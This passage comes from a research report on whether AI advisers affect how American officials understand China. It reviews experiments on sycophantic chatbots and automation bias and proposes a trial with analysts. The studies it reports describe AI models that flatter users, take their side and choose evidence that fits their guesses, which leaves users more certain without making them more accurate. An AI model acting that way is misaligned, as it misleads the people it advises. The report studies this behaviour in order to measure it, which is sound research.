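> Beijing wants to discourage further controls but also keep the AI dialogue going. These aims conflict, because a mere protest would protect the talks but invite more controls. Beijing will probably restrict mineral exports.

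A coder would probably give both answers a 5 for integrative complexity, since each names two aims and explains the trade-off between them. But the answers make opposite forecasts, and both could be wrong about what Beijing wants. Language models easily produce paragraphs like these, which sound informed and could end with almost any conclusion.

A high score also means less when it comes from a model. Leaders' scores may fall before wars because the leaders are worn out, as Suedfeld argues. A model doesn't get tired and can weigh two sides as fluently during a crisis as at any other time, so its score can't serve as the warning sign that a leader's might.

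Comparing claims about Chinese thinking with Chinese officials' statements is a reasonable test for an American official but too easy for an AI model, which has probably read the statements. A harder test would use a matched survey of American and Chinese specialists' fears, with the Chinese ratings kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them. The models and the American specialists would guess those ratings and forecast Beijing's next moves. Each model should answer in both English and Chinese. If a model guessed the fears better than the Americans did but forecast Beijing's moves worse, officials would have reason to use it to describe Chinese fears and leave the forecasts to people.

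## Whether advice from an AI changes how its user sees the rival

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI adviser changes how officials or intelligence analysts see a rival government. According to the Atlantic Council, planners in US Army and NATO programs regard AI simulations of adversaries as critical preparation, partly because the simulations might promote strategic empathy. The closest exercise with officials is NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame in which NATO defense attachés faced an AI playing Russia in the Arctic. It assessed how realistic the AI was but not whether the attachés understood Russia better afterward.

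The nearest evidence comes from military cadets and members of the public, who used AI to discuss quarrels with friends, solve number puzzles, identify aircraft and debate British politics. It suggests that an AI that takes its user's side makes the user more certain they are right, while an ordinary AI may help slightly. Applying either result to officials dealing with a foreign rival is an inference.

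### Advisers that take the user's side

Language models tend to agree with or flatter their users, which is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI endorsed what some participants had done and disapproved of what the others had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

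Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may help explain their effect on users. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 percent of those whose AI had disapproved of their conduct apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose AI had endorsed it. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

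The experiments had no neutral comparison, so the disapproving AI might have caused most of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. An official could likewise assume that an AI adviser approves of a tougher policy on China if it helps draft the policy without commenting on it.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged the user had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes, while the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for advice about China, a polite AI adviser that gives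 both governments' reasons is safer than a blunt one that gives only Washington's.

### Ordinary advisers

Few officials would deliberately choose a chatbot that always agreed with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested something closer to normal use. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger, or whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

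The ordinary AI was sycophantic too, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Yet with the ordinary AI, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. With the more agreeable AI, 77 percent of the considerations supported the user's leaning and most of this convergence disappeared, but the gap was still no wider than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected AI advice to push people apart.

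A slanted adviser can still help by mentioning considerations the user had missed. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. The experiments on quarrels and politics did not measure accuracy.

Participants also guessed what other participants would choose, which is a simple form of perspective-taking. After the ordinary chat, the guesses of people with opposite leanings moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together. The guesses may have become more accurate, or they may have converged on the same wrong answer. Participants were guessing about fellow Americans, with whom they had no conflict in most of the tasks.

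These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, rather than with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The danger therefore seems to come from unusually agreeable models. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several current in September 2026, all of them favored the user's leaning on average. Most favored it less than the ordinary AI in the experiment did, and this tendency had not increased since 2024.

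The convergence may not extend to American and Chinese officials, because it occurred among people who used the same AI in the same language. An American official would probably consult an American model in English, and a Chinese official a Chinese model in Mandarin. Guey and colleagues found that a model's country of origin and the language it is used in both affect which government it favors. Each official might therefore learn something from the AI without their views of the dispute getting any closer.

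### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

An adviser can mislead its user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a number puzzle. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people suspect something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and rated their confidence, and an AI then showed them another sequence.

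When the sequences came from a random list that ignored the guesses, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With a standard chatbot, only 5.9 percent did, although they became more confident. A chatbot that hears "increases by two" tends to offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so can't show that the guess is wrong. (More people dropped out of the random group, which may have made its success rate look better than it was.)

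Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Beijing wants the AI dialogue mainly to slow American companies, and a 40 percent chance that it mainly wants to prevent accidents. The analyst asks an AI for evidence of the first motive and gets three Chinese statements, each of which seems twice as likely under that motive as under the other. Treating them as a fair sample, the analyst multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, from 1.5 to 12, and becomes 92 percent sure. But if the AI could have found three such statements whichever motive was real, they are not evidence for either one, and the analyst should still be 60 percent sure.

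Having the AI argue against the user helps only partly. When Batista and Griffiths instructed the AI to choose sequences that contradicted each guess, 14.1 percent of participants found the rule. That was higher than the rate with the standard chatbot but about half the rate with the random list. An AI adviser on China might therefore do better to present a fair sample of what Chinese officials have said than to look for statements that contradict the analyst.

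Participants in the puzzle couldn't look for evidence elsewhere, as an analyst can, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ready-made answer stops people from checking other sources. Whether it does depends partly on how much they trust the AI.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied trust in AI advice in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew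 the most.

Future officers did better than the public on this task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public group. This suggests training may help, though the cadets may also have differed from the public before they enrolled.

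Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often. In about 45 percent of trials, they kept a wrong answer despite the AI's correct advice. Some participants may simply have been sure of their first answer. Kahn and colleagues give an example of this mistake from 1988, when the combat system of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. An official who expects hostility from Beijing might likewise dismiss an AI's correct judgment that an incident alert is sincere.

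In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. Analysts have no such guide to a rival's fears, which may make wrong advice harder to spot. They also have firmer opinions about China than most people do about silhouettes, so they may be quicker to reject correct advice. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

Accurate information about the adviser's record might reduce both errors. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The description made little difference to the public group. An agency could tell its analysts how well an AI adviser has guessed Chinese specialists' views in the past, if someone has measured this.

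### Mediators and advocates for the other side

AI can also relay views between people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator for small groups in Britain discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticized that statement, and the AI revised it.

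In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, although the human mediators were amateurs. In separate groups, agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of members on each side of the question, rose by about eight percentage points after discussions with the AI. A shift from an even split to 54 percent against 46 is a gain of eight points. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

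Tessler and colleagues measured what participants thought about the issue, not how well they understood each other, so AI's apparent advantage over direct contact in that last comparison may not reflect better understanding. People who read the opposing opinions may have learned a lot about the other side and still disagreed with it. An American official who understands Beijing's objections to chip controls but still supports the controls would look like a failure on this measure.

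Positions on Brexit, where the researchers expected people to be more entrenched, did not move at all. The method also depends on participants contributing in good faith, whereas governments might exaggerate their demands to pull the common statement toward them. It seems better suited to unofficial meetings of American and Chinese experts than to official talks. There is little other evidence to go on, since researchers have done relatively little to test whether such tools work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

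A simpler tool suggests calmer wording before someone sends a message. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, Americans who disagreed about gun control had better conversations when one of them received such suggestions, but their views on gun control didn't change. Similar software could make a diplomat's messages more respectful, and perhaps raise the messages' complexity scores, without teaching the diplomat anything about the rival.

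An AI could also argue the other side's case. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that challenged users made them less certain, which would help an overconfident analyst but harm one who was confident and right. People also saw those chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. *Devil's AI-vocate* (Weber, 2026) explores whether structured conversations with a language model can help people respect opposing political views. Respect may make people more willing to listen, but it doesn't necessarily make their understanding of the other side more accurate.

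### From personal quarrels to disputes between states

Some of these findings should apply to officials more readily than others. An official who asks an AI about Beijing, like someone who complains to it about a roommate, gives their own side's version with no one there to correct it. The official may be more easily misled, because people know their roommates well enough to notice when an AI misdescribes them, while few American officials have spent much time with the Chinese leaders whose motives they ask about.

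Willingness to apologize is a less useful measure for officials. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined being in situations where online readers had already judged them to be in the wrong, so an apology was a sensible response. There is no such verdict on chip controls, and a concession to a rival can invite further demands. An official who becomes less willing to compromise after talking to an AI may have been flattered, or may have learned something discouraging about the rival. For officials, the more relevant findings are that sycophantic advice made people more certain and contained less about the other side.

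It is also unclear whether serving officials would respond as strongly as the public. Kertzer's comparison of elites and the public gives some reason to expect similar reactions, but the cadets were less likely to follow bad advice. Analysts also have editors and colleagues who may catch a one-sided account.

Colleagues don't always correct each other, though. In the experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, groups revised their estimates of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) also reports that group discussion can leave the effect of an experimental treatment largely unchanged. If everyone in an office has consulted the same AI, a meeting may confirm the AI's mistakes instead of correcting them.

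### A trial with analysts

A randomized trial could test the effect directly. Researchers would recruit people who analyze US-China relations and assign each of them by chance to one of three groups:

| Group | Help available |
|---|---|
| No AI | A packet of documents |
| Ordinary adviser | The same packet and a standard AI model |
| Rival's view | The same packet and the same model, with instructions to present the other government's view and give a source for each claim |

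American analysts in the third group would get the Chinese view, and Chinese analysts the American view. Everyone would have the same amount of time. The packet should contain the sources the third group's adviser cites, so that any advantage comes from how the AI presents them, not from extra reading. To avoid the problem in the number puzzle, the adviser should choose its sources before it learns what the analyst believes.

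The researchers would also have to check that the AI advisers behaved as planned. They could follow *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI and examined both the AI's replies and participants' impressions of them. Impressions matter because an analyst may mistake a neutral answer for approval.

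To test accuracy, the researchers would first run the matched survey of American and Chinese specialists' fears and keep the ratings unpublished. The analysts would guess the other country's ratings before and after the session and say how sure they were each time. If an AI adviser makes them surer without making their guesses more accurate, it has done harm that neither they nor their supervisors would easily notice.

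The researchers could also use the ratings to identify which of the adviser's claims were correct. When claims contradicted an analyst's first guess, they could count how often analysts accepted a wrong claim and how often they rejected a correct one, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft. An average accuracy score would not distinguish these two errors, which call for opposite training.

Each group needs about 175 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for the tracker. The three groups therefore need about 525 people from each country if the researchers want separate results for Americans and Chinese. Correcting for two comparisons, one between each AI group and the group without AI, raises the number to about 211 per group. Adjusting for the guesses made before the session can reduce the number needed. If those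 guesses correlate at .6 with the later ones, the adjustment removes 36 percent of the variance and lowers 175 to 112.

Even 175 people per group may be too few. If an ordinary adviser improves accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, the trial would need about 1,090 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the improvement. A smaller trial that found no difference couldn't rule out a benefit of that size.

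Recruitment would be difficult. Cerny and Truex surveyed nearly 500 American professionals, but participating in a two-session trial takes much more effort than answering a survey. Serving Chinese officials would almost certainly be unavailable, so the Chinese participants would have to be scholars and graduate students. A pilot with students in both countries could at least show whether the analysts understood the questions and whether the advisers followed their instructions.

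### Scoring what analysts write without AI

A week after the session, each analyst would write two short memos without AI, each on how the other government sees a dispute. The session would have covered only one of the two disputes. Coders who don't know each analyst's group would score the memos for integrative complexity and use the tracker's second code to record how each memo treats the rival's view.

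If the analysts wrote with AI, the scores would partly measure the AI's writing. Suppose analysts' own paragraphs average 2.5 in all three groups and the AI's paragraphs average 4.5. If analysts in the two AI groups took half their paragraphs from the AI, their memos would average 3.5, one point above the group without AI, even if they had learned nothing. AI-drafted speeches create the same problem for anyone who scores officials' public statements. AI writing could also hide harm, because an analyst who had stopped reading Chinese sources could still hand in a memo that looked thoughtful.

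Even when analysts write without AI, they may repeat phrases they remember from the adviser. The week's delay should reduce this, and the second memo helps to detect it. If scores rise only for the dispute the session covered, the analysts have probably remembered an answer. If scores rise for both disputes, the analysts may have picked up a habit of considering the other side, or only a style of writing, so the coders should also check each memo's claims about the rival against the specialists' ratings.

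At the end of the study, the researchers should let the analysts choose which adviser to keep. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to an AI that had endorsed their conduct than to one that had disapproved. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people slightly preferred the ordinary AI to the more agreeable one. Analysts might decide that an adviser presenting Beijing's view was biased toward Beijing and stop using it, even if it had made their guesses more accurate. The agency would then have to either require them to consult it or give them its findings another way, such as in a briefing by a colleague.
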